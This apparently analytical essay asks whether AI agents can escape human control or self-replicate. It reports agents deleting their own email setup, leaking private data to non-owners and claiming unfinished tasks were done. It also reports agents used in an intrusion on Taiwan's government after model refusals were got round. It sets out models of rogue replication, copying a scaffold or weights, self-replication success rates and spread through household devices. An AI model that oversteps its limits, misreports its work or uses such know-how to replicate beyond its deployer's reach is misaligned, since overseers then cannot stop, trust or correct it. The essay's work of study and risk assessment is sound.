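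The agents had unrestricted access to a shell, the program that runs text commands on a computer, and some had administrator rights. They could use tools without limits and rewrite their own instructions. Each agent also had an email account and a place on Discord, a chat service where its owner and others could talk to it. The researchers kept one important control by running each agent in its own virtual machine on rented servers, away from anyone's personal files. Twenty AI researchers then tried to break the agents and found at least ten significant security breaches.

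In one case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner emailed the agent a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. She later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting individual messages, and when she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. Ash asked her to confirm, and when she did, it wiped its email program and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Ash could not use email until its owner reinstalled the software by hand.

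Ash did seek approval before doing something drastic, but from the wrong person. Without an approval gate to send the request to the deployer, the model has to work out whose permission counts, and the agents in this experiment were bad at that. Later, another researcher who did not own Ash invented a deadline, and Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. It then sent him the full text of nine of them.

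Jarvis, which managed a fictional owner's mailbox, refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email. When a researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis provided it, including the Social Security number, the bank account and some medical details.

The agents on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in similar ways. Doug and Mira listed files, ran commands and transferred data for someone who wasn't their owner and gave no good reason. Doug became suspicious and refused when a stranger asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner, but it revealed the owner's private email address in the same exchange. The researchers also recorded wasted computing, an agent that accepted an impostor as its owner, and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a job when it hadn't.

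Agents also refused to help forge the sender of an email and rejected some attempts to manipulate them. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and did not try to measure how often each kind occurs, so the experiment can't show whether the open-weight model was less safe than the hosted one. The two sets of agents also had different owners, used different Discord servers and faced different attacks.

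The sandbox probably protected the researchers' own computers from accidents, but it did not stop the agents from leaking information through email and chat, which their owners had allowed them to use. A stricter sandbox could have blocked those channels, but it would have made the agents useless as assistants.

The results on independence are less alarming. People started most of the agents' actions and gave most of the high-level direction. The heartbeat and the scheduler would have let an agent pursue a long project alone, for example by writing itself a list of steps and working through it every half hour, but the agents rarely or never did this unless someone explicitly told them to. Even Ash, whose owner had told it to act autonomously, kept asking for detailed instructions. Bugs in the scheduling features might have been part of the reason, but the researchers saw no change after an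 update on 10 February fixed some of them. Agents also needed a lot of help with setup, although one configured an email service by itself over several hours.

The agents on Kimi K2.5 used an open-weight model, but they were probably not fully self-hosted. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, and each virtual machine had only 20 gigabytes of storage, so the model must have run on another server. Whoever operated that server could have cut the agents off, as Anthropic could have cut off Doug and Mira. The owners or the company that rented out the virtual machines could also have shut the machines down. The harm was small, since most of the sensitive data was fictional and the worst loss was an email setup that had taken a long time to install.

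### The operation against Taiwan

Five months later, attackers used the same scaffold to do real damage. On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security firm Dream described a campaign against what it called a government in Asia. Ynetnews reports that Taiwan confirmed the attack the next day. Dream had found an archive of nearly 1,400 files that the attackers had left online. It contained the software they had built and records of what it had done.

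The attackers had combined Hermes and OpenClaw into one system that ran up to eight agents at once. The records label the agents A to Q, according to Exploring ChatGPT, a newsletter that cites Dream. In 12 waves from 1 to 4 July, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took at least 2,564 personnel records. The personnel records came from the justice ministry, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days*. The agents also obtained a lasting way back into government systems.

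The operation then widened to a nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies, the government's computer suppliers and a government email system. Dream, quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, described only scanning these targets for weaknesses, not breaking into them, though news reports often call them further victims.

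None of these accounts identifies the model. CyberScoop reports at the start of its article that the attackers used open-source models, but the only open-source products it names are the two scaffolds. TechRadar calls the operation "fully open source" in the headline of *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*. This is the mistake people made about ChaosGPT, and it matters more here because readers may take the attack as proof of what open-weight models can do.

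The only clue about the model is that someone had to get around its refusals before it would do the work. Tenable says in one passage that the agents did this, while CyberScoop says the attackers did. An "uncensored" open-weight model would presumably have complied without persuasion, so the attackers probably used a model whose refusals were at least partly intact, which could be a hosted model or an unmodified open-weight one. If it was hosted, the provider either failed to notice the campaign or noticed too late to prevent the thefts.

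Accounts also differ on how independent the agents were. ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that Kenny Huang, chair of the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes the attack was the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs called it a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with AI agents. Dream preferred the term "near-autonomous" and stressed that building such a system took careful adjustment by skilled people.

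"Near-autonomous" seems the best description of the operation. Tenable quotes Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, explaining that people "selected the targets, defined the objectives, assembled the framework". Within those limits, the agents chose which systems to examine and tried another approach when one failed, without waiting for approval. Tenable adds that the agents chose when to expand into new sectors. If so, this is the closest the operation came to agents exceeding their instructions. But the new targets fit what Tenable describes as China's known intelligence priorities in Taiwan, so the operators may have welcomed them.

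No one has confirmed who the attackers were. They wrote to each other in the simplified characters used in mainland China, and Tenable thinks the most likely explanation is a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker, though it doesn't rule out the state itself. Only Dream has published an analysis of the archive, so many of the details depend on one company that sells security products. The ministry's confirmation makes it much harder to doubt that the attack happened.

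The attackers evidently had approval turned off during the waves, and a sandbox that blocked access to outside computers would have defeated their purpose. The harm was serious, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they lost control. The lasting access they gained gave them a way to return, and there is no report of an agent running on the government's machines. They were in charge from the choice of target to the end, like the extortion gang that wants its agent to stop once the victim pays. Taiwan's officials could clean up the affected systems, but they could not switch off the agents.

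### A lone operator with Hermes and DeepSeek

A smaller case offers better evidence about open-weight models because the model is known. On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who goes by knaithe or KnYuan. The hacker had misconfigured Hermes and accidentally exposed their whole workspace, including logs of the agent's sessions. The agent used a reasoning model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models.

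The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, reports that the hacker directed the agent over Telegram and that Western AI platforms had refused the offensive tasks. The hosted models' refusals seem to have worked as intended, but the hacker used a model that would comply. It isn't clear whether the hacker ran DeepSeek's model privately or paid to use it on a company's servers. If it ran on a company's servers, the company could have closed the account, provided it noticed the misuse and was willing to act.

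The two accounts differ on how much the agent did. The OECD's entry says it compromised systems and stole data. Tenable, which summarises Unit 42's findings in more detail, says the agent scanned for weaknesses by itself, but the hacker manually carried out the confirmed thefts from three targets and ran the commands on 11 other systems. If Tenable is right, this open-weight agent could search for victims without supervision, but the hacker still had to do the most damaging work.

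That division of labour may not last. Tenable also describes JADEPUFFER, an extortion campaign in which an agent worked out why a step had failed and issued a correction within 31 seconds. Approving each step would have slowed that agent considerably, so attackers have the same reason to skip approval as a hurried programmer. They can still close the program afterwards, but a person who isn't watching has very little time to prevent any particular action.

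## What counts as escape when there is no sandbox

To judge whether an AI agent has escaped, it is more useful to ask whether the person who started it can still stop it than whether it got out of a sandbox. News reports often use the sandbox standard, but an agent that never had a sandbox can't escape by that standard, so the least restricted agents would have the best safety record.

An agent has escaped if it or any copy it has made keeps running against its deployer's wishes and the deployer can no longer stop it. Copies count because a copy on another machine can keep running after the deployer closes the original. The definition doesn't depend on how badly the agent behaves. The OpenClaw agent that deleted the email of Meta's director of alignment had not escaped, because she could still get to the computer it was using and stop it.

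A model provider or a cloud company may be able to stop an agent when its deployer can't, so an escaped agent might run only until one of them notices it. An agent that nobody can stop is much worse, and is what most people fear when they talk about escape.

"Loss of control" is a broader term than "escape". In September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel on AI described it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. An agent that ignores every instruction but stops when its owner unplugs the computer would fit that description without having escaped.

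People also disagree about whether the word "rogue" applies to an agent that is still pursuing the goal it was given. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* discusses an article that denied that OpenAI's models had gone rogue when they broke into Hugging Face. Whoever is right, an agent still working on its assigned task can be as hard to stop as one that has developed its own aims.

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* proposes sorting possible catastrophes by whether they involve a "rogue deployment", in which a model runs without the safety measures that are supposed to be in place. This distinction works well for an AI company that has such measures but badly for a deployer who never installed any, because either all of the deployer's agents count as rogue, including the obedient ones, or none do.

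### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (October 2026) distinguishes four things people tend to lump together: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He says AI agents have already broken in and broken out, while full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical but may not be far off.

Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to someone else's system, through technical skill or trickery. Human criminals do this all the time. Sourbut estimates that these break-ins cost trillions of dollars a year worldwide but considers the problem largely manageable, because defenders look for the same flaws as the criminals and patch them.

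An agent breaks out when it gets past the barriers around it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out and also reached outside systems, but either can happen alone. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* points out that in many of that year's other incidents, the testers had given the agents internet access, so the agents could reach outside systems without breaking out. An agent could also leave its sandbox to finish a task and never touch anyone else's computer.

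An agent that has left its sandbox usually hasn't fully escaped, because it still runs on its deployer's machine or depends on an account that the deployer can close. An agent with no sandbox has one fewer barrier to get past, but to escape fully it still has to find somewhere to run that its deployer doesn't control.

In insider infiltration, an agent works against an organisation from inside it, so it doesn't need to leave. The organisation may be able to stop the agent at any time but not know that it should. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure, so people may disagree about whether insider infiltration is still hypothetical.

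People can use agents to break into systems without the agents going rogue. The agents that attacked Taiwan's government, for example, did what their operators wanted. A release, in which someone launches an unstoppable agent, may differ from an escape only in that the deployer intended it.

Self-replication is also different from escape. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying a working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision, including the weights, the software and everything needed to run them. In one of its test scenarios, an agent has to keep a service running as demand changes, and starting more copies may be a sensible way to do that. If the copies run on the deployer's own servers, the agent has replicated, but the deployer can still shut everything down. Another scenario, which is closer to escape, tests whether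 the agent replicates under the threat of termination when an automated process periodically scales back the running services.

### METR's rogue replication model

The most detailed account of how agents might stay outside human control is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. It follows a population of agents from its origin to the point where the authorities can't shut it down.

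1. A capable model gets outside its developer's control. The developer might publish the weights, a thief might steal them, or the model might copy itself out of the company's servers. An open-weight model completes this stage on the day of its release.
2. An agent built on the model starts running without answering to anyone. A person may arrange this on purpose, or the agent may get away from a deployer who wanted to keep it.
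3. The agent makes money. METR's main example is business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades a company to pay into the wrong account. METR estimated that agents with 5 percent of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.
4. The agents spend the money on computing power and run more copies of themselves. They have no legal identity, but METR thought they could get through basic customer checks by using shell companies, or buy gaming graphics cards from ordinary shops.
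5. The agents spread across many hidden groups of machines so that no single raid can stop them. METR consulted experts and concluded that agents which used known anonymity methods competently could probably hide most of these groups.

METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. But its staff disagreed about whether rogue agents would ever reach a significant scale, and METR decided not to prioritize this threat model. It was also unsure how much a large rogue population would add to the damage that malicious people could do with the same technology.

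"No decisive barrier" means only that METR found no single obstacle that would stop a competent population of agents. An actual agent would have to get through every stage, and a series of moderate obstacles can be very hard to pass even if none of them is decisive.

The customer checks in stage 4 are one such obstacle. In tests published in April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best models could navigate cloud companies' websites, rent machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed the identity-check test completely, and the institute concluded that they would struggle to use the ordinary financial system without a human accomplice. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they may no longer fail this test. An agent can also avoid some of these checks by using cryptocurrency.

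Agents that bought gaming cards in shops could run many copies of a small model fairly easily, but they would have much more trouble running a model near the frontier. The largest gaming cards have about 32 gigabytes of memory. A heavily compressed Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters would fit on one card, but GLM-5.2, even with its weights compressed to half their size, would need about 24, connected well enough to work as one machine.

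*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a population like METR's could become more dangerous even if nobody improved it. Copies that hid better or earned more would survive and multiply, while the others disappeared. Over time, this would favour agents that are good at surviving, whatever their original purpose, until people could no longer regain control. But this selection needs many generations of copies that differ in ways that affect survival, and defenders would adapt too. The argument is a good reason to stop a small population early, but it doesn't show that one is more likely to form.

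### Copying the weights or only the scaffold

METR's agents run their own copies of the model, but an agent can replicate by copying far less. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from March 2026, points out that only a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Anyone can download the rest of the scaffold for free, and the new copy can use the same hosted model as the original.

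In the post's example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a cloud company. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to create a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies over its text files and starts the new instance. According to the post, current models can easily do all of this. GLM-5.2's weights are about 30 million times larger than BobClaw's text files. At a slow home upload speed of 10 megabits per second, the text files would take a fraction of a second to upload and the weights about two weeks.

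The agent still depends on the provider. If the provider closes the account, the copy is just a folder of text. Cloud companies can also shut down the server, and payment companies can cut off the money. But an agent might hide its server or switch from one cryptocurrency to another, so the post rates shutdown as anywhere from simple to very difficult.

The agent could also switch to a different model. In *persona self replication experiment*, from April 2026, a persona (a consistent character that a model takes on) directed its own reproduction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model. It worked, and the original persona had trouble telling the copy from itself. But a copy with a similar personality may be running on a model too weak to rent its next server. A provider can therefore reliably cut off an agent that copies only its scaffold, unless the agent has already arranged to use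 another model that is capable enough.

An agent built on an open-weight model can copy its text files to a new machine and download the same weights from a public website, so it doesn't have to smuggle them out. On a server with a 10-gigabit connection, downloading GLM-5.2 would take about 20 minutes. No provider could then cut off the copy. The agent's main problem would be finding a machine with enough memory.

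*Personality Self-Replicators* regards weight copying as the more severe threat, partly because a model able to do it would be advanced enough that takeover is a real risk. That reasoning makes sense for hosted models, whose developers guard the weights, but not for open-weight models, because a fairly modest agent can download its own weights. An open-weight agent that copied itself this way would be harder to stop than BobClaw, but the copying alone would not show that it was especially capable.

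A hosted model might also try to publish its own weights. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, thinks it would be fair to call this escaping. The published files would do nothing until someone ran them, and each new user could switch off their own copy, but the original company could no longer stop the model from running. Goedecke suggests such a model might survive without having to resist anyone, by being useful enough that people paid to keep it running.

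### Four cases

Suppose a hobbyist runs a small open-weight model on a home computer, with no sandbox and no approval gates. The agent starts emailing strangers and ignores typed instructions to stop. The hobbyist can unplug the computer, so this is not an escape. If the agent has set itself to restart, the hobbyist may have to wipe the disk as well. The emails can't be unsent and may do real harm, but the agent would have escaped only if a working copy were running somewhere else.

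Suppose an agent rents a server with its owner's card, as BobClaw did, but without being told to. The owner can still stop it if she sees the charge, either by logging in and deleting the server or by cancelling the card and waiting for the cloud company to cut it off. She may not notice for some time, though, since a server running OpenClaw looks much like any other small web application. The agent has escaped if it opens an account that she can't get into and pays with its own money. *Personality Self-Replicators* also lists several free hosting services that could run OpenClaw, so the agent may not need any money at first.

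Free services are useful mainly to an agent that calls a hosted model, and the model's provider can still cut that agent off. With current hardware, an agent needs a powerful server to run a large, capable open-weight model independently, and such a server is expensive and more likely to attract attention.

Launching a worm on purpose is a release if the person meant it to be unstoppable, and misuse if they kept a way to turn it off. A launch can also become an escape later. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, launched a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It spread much faster than he had intended, and he couldn't stop it. An AI worm that went beyond its launcher's plan in this way would have escaped, even though a person had launched it on purpose.

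The last case is an agent whose owner has forgotten it. OpenClaw's heartbeat feature can keep an agent working every half hour for months while nobody reads the results. *Personality Self-Replicators* counts an inattentive owner as a case in which a human is no longer in control. But an owner who could end the run within a minute of being reminded has only neglected the agent. She could later lose the power to stop it, for example by losing the server password and access to the email account needed to reset it. If she would want the agent stopped but can no longer stop it, the agent has escaped, even though it never tried to.

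### Whether release counts against the claim

The disputed claim is that escape is implausible in the near term. It isn't obvious whether that claim would have been wrong if someone released an agent tomorrow and nobody could stop it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a reason to count deliberate release as escape. It argues that one person releasing a capable agent without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control, and it treats weak demonstrations such as ChaosGPT as a hint of what a better agent might attempt. The people an agent harms have little reason to care whether it got away or someone released it. Some people also seem willing to release such agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a young entrepreneur who wants to create and release self-replicating agents because he thinks it would be exciting.

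The case against counting a release as escape is that it shows very little about what agents do when people try to keep control of them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from the research group Palisade, treats worms that people deploy and agents that replicate on their own initiative as separate threats. It says that such agents face additional barriers and that current systems may have no persistent motivation to replicate. In a release, the deployer writes that motivation into the prompt. The remedies also differ, since the law can deter a person from launching a worm but cannot deter a model.

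The right answer depends on what someone wants to conclude from the claim. The Understanding AI essay is mainly about organisations that delegate work to agents and want to supervise them. A stranger releasing an agent doesn't refute the essay's argument, because it doesn't show that an organisation's controls failed. But people also cite the claim as a reason not to worry about uncontrollable agents in the next few years, and for that purpose it has to cover agents that people release deliberately as well as agents that escape.

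## Whether open-weight agents can spread on their own

An agent built on an open-weight model can download another copy of its weights at any time. To spread without a person's help, it also needs another computer, the right to run programs there, and enough skill to install the model and start the next copy. In 2026 tests, open-weight models completed all of these steps, but only on computers that researchers had made easy to break into. Whether an agent could keep spreading on the real internet depends on several quantities that nobody has measured.

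### Breaking in and installing a copy

The most complete test is in Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In each run, an agent and its target occupied two isolated containers on a server with graphics chips (GPUs), which large models need to run at a useful speed. The target was a web application with one security flaw. In the prompt, Palisade named the target and told the agent to break in, find the login details stored there, and use them to install a working copy of a model and its scaffold. The agent then worked without human help, and it ran in YOLO mode, so nobody approved its commands. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests from its new location.

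With open-weight models, one agent broke in and then started a second to do the copying, so that neither would run out of context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The hosted models, Claude and GPT, each worked as a single agent. They have no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Their results show how well a stronger agent can break in and install a model, but not that a hosted model can copy itself.

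| Model doing the work | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open-weight) | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (open-weight) | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (hosted) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
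| GPT-5.4 (hosted) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Someone who wants to release a worm can reword the prompt until the model complies, or use a version with its refusals removed, so the rate without refusals is a better guide to what that person could do. The Qwen models often refused, citing unauthorised access, but Palisade could get round this by presenting the job as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation. Refusal rates also varied widely between targets. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 percent of runs against the first target, in none of 114 runs against a second, and in 78 percent of runs against later ones.

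The samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 47 percent, and it may not be better at this than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. But it clearly can do the whole job, and it is an earlier version of the Qwen model that Willison ran on his laptop.

Most of the failures came after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 30 of its 47 runs, but started the copying agent in only 15 of those. Nine of those agents transferred the weights, and all nine copies worked. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control in 28 runs and transferred the weights in 27, but got the copy running in only 16. Palisade says the later failures usually came from running out of context or from transfers that timed out. If so, better scaffolds might raise the success rate without any improvement in the models. Palisade had not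 tuned its scaffolds or trained any model for the task.

Earlier experiments at Fudan University in Shanghai also suggest that older models can install a copy of themselves. In one study, the researchers told agents to replicate and gave them the tools to do it. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, an agent on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B made a separate working copy in five of ten trials, and one on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so in nine of ten. When something was missing or another program got in the way, the agents fixed the problem, stopped the program or restarted the machine. In March 2025, Pan and colleagues at Fudan reported a 70 percent success rate for the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, again with direct access to the target machine. Qwen3.6-27B had a fairly similar success rate in Palisade's test, 57 percent of the runs in which it had already gained full control, although the two set-ups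 differed.

Hosted models quickly got better at producing working copies. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, gained full control in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, produced 29 in 36 runs, excluding those it refused. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of its runs. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed every time, and its successor of the same size succeeded in 13 percent of runs.

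A model can keep spreading only if its copies can make further copies, so Palisade launched attacks on new targets from successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B. The model succeeded in 9 percent of runs at the second step and in 6 percent of the runs it didn't refuse at the third. Each step involved a different security flaw, so the rate may have fallen because the later targets were harder, not because the copies were worse.

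Palisade also tested whether an agent could spread through a chain of ordinary rented machines. It started Qwen3.6-27B in Canada with a single prompt. The agent broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy there did the same to one in India. The three targets had different flaws, and no one intervened. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and Palisade then ended the experiment while the last copy could still continue.

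This shows that a chain can happen, but not how often one would. If each step had the 33 percent success rate of the main test, three in a row would succeed about 4 percent of the time. The copies also never had to search for a target, because Palisade had set up each machine so that the same name always led to the next one.

A preprint from Toronto and partner institutions, published in June 2026, describes a worm that searches for its own targets and devises an attack to suit each machine it finds. Conventional worms are usually less flexible. Mirai, which infected huge numbers of household devices in 2016, tried default passwords and carried ready-made attacks for a limited range of products. The researchers kept their worm on an isolated network and withheld some details to prevent misuse, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. The agents scanned their network,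 exploited a flaw and copied model weights to other machines in a GPU cluster. Palisade's agents skipped the scanning step, though scanning a closed test network is far easier than finding suitable victims on the internet.

### Spreading over cheap devices

All of these copies needed GPUs, and most computers on the internet don't have enough of them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could run on household devices instead. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous uses of AI. They targeted "internet of things" devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Many of these have weak security and belong to people who never think of them as computers.

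The researchers first showed that a group of unbranded TV boxes could run a useful model. They bought 15 boxes for about $55 each and split Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google, across them because no single box has enough memory for it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, so each box ran two layers and passed its results to the next.

The cluster produced 0.39 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token plan takes about 43 minutes, and a job that requires 50,000 tokens would take a day and a half. A model on a proper server does the same work in minutes.

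Zhou and Freeman then tested whether a small model could set up AI software on devices it had never seen. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of the nine types of hardware. It installed Llama3.1-8B rather than a copy of itself, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The report adds that the researchers deliberately left out the break-in because earlier work had covered it, and that Qwen3.5-9B could not complete the full sequence of steps.

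The model did better when each "generation" left notes for the next about what had worked and what hadn't. The rate of successful set-ups rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent, as Centrum.cz reports. The weights stayed the same throughout, so a population of agents could get better at spreading just by passing on text files. This is a small, artificial version of the selection process that *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns about, but the notes made improvement much faster than it would be if it relied on random differences between copies.

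GLM-5.2, a much larger model, attempted the whole sequence in a closed network of eight Android devices emulated in software. It reached all eight in four of five trials. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the study to complete this test.

The emulated Android devices in the test were trivial to get into. Android has a debugging connection that lets developers control a device remotely, and on these devices anyone could use it without a password or confirmation. Some cheap TV boxes ship this way, but Zhou and Freeman regard the result as an upper limit on what would happen in the real world.

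GLM-5.2 also didn't move onto the devices it took over. It ran on a separate server and put a test system on each device, according to The Geek's *Anthropic использовала подход Яндекса для изучения угроз распространения ИИ*. Shutting down that server would have ended the attack. GLM-5.2 would need more than 400 of the TV boxes to run on them, if hardware requirements grew in proportion to model size, and it would probably run too slowly to do anything.

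The open-weight model that completed the sequence in Anthropic's experiments is too big for the devices, and the models that fit can't complete it. According to the study, as reported in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), the least capable model that could replicate is still more capable than any model the hardware could run. The researchers summarized the result as "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

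Saxton tested a model at the very bottom of the size range, with 1 billion parameters, on the cheap computer that controls some of his household devices. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could use. It followed the rules but tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. He tested only one model for one evening, but a model that fits easily on a single cheap device still makes mistakes that would ruin a long series of installations.

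Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to reach GLM-5.2's level on this task by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their historical rate. Agents that carry their own weights from device to device might follow soon after. The forecast is bold because GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so a model about one twenty-fifth of its size would have to catch up within half a year. However, the smaller model would only have to match GLM-5.2 at finding devices and installing software on them. Small models can improve abruptly at this, as the jump from 0 to 13 percent between two Qwen models of equal size shows.

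Even if the forecast is right, it concerns a test in which the model did not have to break into any devices. A small model that passed the test would still have to get into real devices and run its next attempt on the slow hardware it had captured. Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with open-weight ones, so an independent replication of the study would be particularly valuable.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that within a year, or sooner, AI might hijack the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of devices under an attacker's control. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that this surprised security experts. The experiments published a month later support a much weaker claim. They did not show an agent replicating through commercial data centres, and a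 network of slow devices would have little computing power.

Kimwolf, a conventional botnet made up mostly of Android TV boxes, infected more than two million devices. Anthropic estimates that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of a model like Gemma 4, with 15 devices per copy. But the copies together would have no more computing power than about 40 Nvidia H100 chips, which would fit in five ordinary AI servers. Such a network would not be a powerful adversary, and would be worrying mainly because nobody could turn it off from one place.

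### How many copies each copy would have to make

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. The same idea works for agents. Let R be the average number of working copies that each copy makes before someone removes it:

R = attempts before removal × share of attempts that meet a suitable machine × success rate on suitable machines

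If R, the average number of copies each agent makes, is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the population dies out. At R = 0.8, one released agent leads to about five agents in total, counting itself (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). If R is 2, the tenth generation of copies has 1,024 members.

Suppose first that every machine an agent tries is suitable. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 6 percent of the time at the third step of Palisade's chain. At that rate, each copy has to make 17 attempts to push R above 1 (17 × 0.06 = 1.02). Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 33 percent of the time against the first target, and at that rate 4 attempts are enough (4 × 0.33 = 1.32).

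If only one machine in a hundred is suitable, the agent with a 33 percent success rate has to make over 300 attempts before someone removes it, and the one with a 6 percent rate has to make almost 1,700.

R is an average, so a line of copies can die out by bad luck even when R is above 1. If every copy makes exactly 4 attempts, each with a 33 percent chance of success, a line that starts from a single agent has a little over a 40 percent chance of dying out. Someone who wanted to release a worm could start it several times, but an agent that escaped by accident might get only one chance.

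Nobody has measured how quickly people would remove such agents or how many machines on the internet would suit them. The success rate is known only for a few artificial targets. Most objections to the experiments amount to saying that, in the real world, agents would succeed much less often, find far fewer suitable machines, or be removed much sooner.

#### Soft targets

Palisade's agents attacked very weak targets. Each application had a single, simple flaw, and none had a web application firewall, a limit on repeated attempts or software to detect intruders. Each also contained login details for the computer it ran on. Real applications rarely expose these, so an attacker would usually have to take several more steps to gain control of the machine.

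Palisade concedes all of this but replies that the four types of flaw it used appear regularly in real software, and that the new part of its work was what happened after the break-in. It also cites the security firm AISLE, which found that small open-weight models with well-designed scaffolds can match frontier models on some hacking tasks.

The reply is a good defence of the experiment, but it doesn't justify using 33 percent as the success rate for real machines. The attack on Taiwan's government is better evidence that agents can get into real systems. But skilled people chose those targets and built the software for that purpose, and the agents were stealing data, which doesn't require installing a large model on the victim's computer. A worm would have to break in and install the model again and again, with no one to adjust it.

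An agent doesn't need a high success rate to spread if it can try many machines using few resources. Conventional worms can spread through poorly secured machines alone because the internet has so many of them. Kimwolf reached two million devices without defeating any well-defended system. Spreading is harder for an AI worm because its targets must be both poorly secured and capable of running the model.

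#### Scarce hardware

Few machines meet both conditions. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100 chips and about 119 gigabytes of disk space for its weights. The smaller models that Palisade tested need one A100, an older data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, though heavily compressed versions can also run on the best gaming cards. Only a small fraction of the servers reachable over the public internet have chips like these. Palisade thinks the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with these chips that are both reachable and vulnerable, but it did not test that step.

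It replies that both trends favour the agents, because capable models are getting smaller and GPUs more common. That is true, but owners of expensive GPUs have reason to protect them and keep them busy, so the number of suitable machines may grow more slowly than the number of GPUs.

An agent could avoid this problem by renting machines, as in METR's rogue replication model. An A100 costs only $1 to $2 an hour, but the agent's income would then limit R.

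An agent could also spread through household devices. These are far more common than GPU servers and often have no real protection, so a much larger share of its attempts would reach a suitable machine. But it would make far fewer attempts. Centrum.cz reports that setting up the AI software took the smaller model in Anthropic's study 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150 hours. An agent that needs 15 devices for each copy also has to take over all 15 before it has copied itself once. An agent can thus find many suitable machines or make many attempts, but the experiments published so far don't show one that does both.

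#### Conspicuous transfers

An agent that copies 119 gigabytes to a machine and then keeps its GPUs busy is fairly easy to notice. Jamieson O'Reilly, an outside cybersecurity expert, told The Guardian that such transfers would be conspicuous, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. If defenders remove copies soon after they appear, a high success rate at copying itself won't help the agent much.

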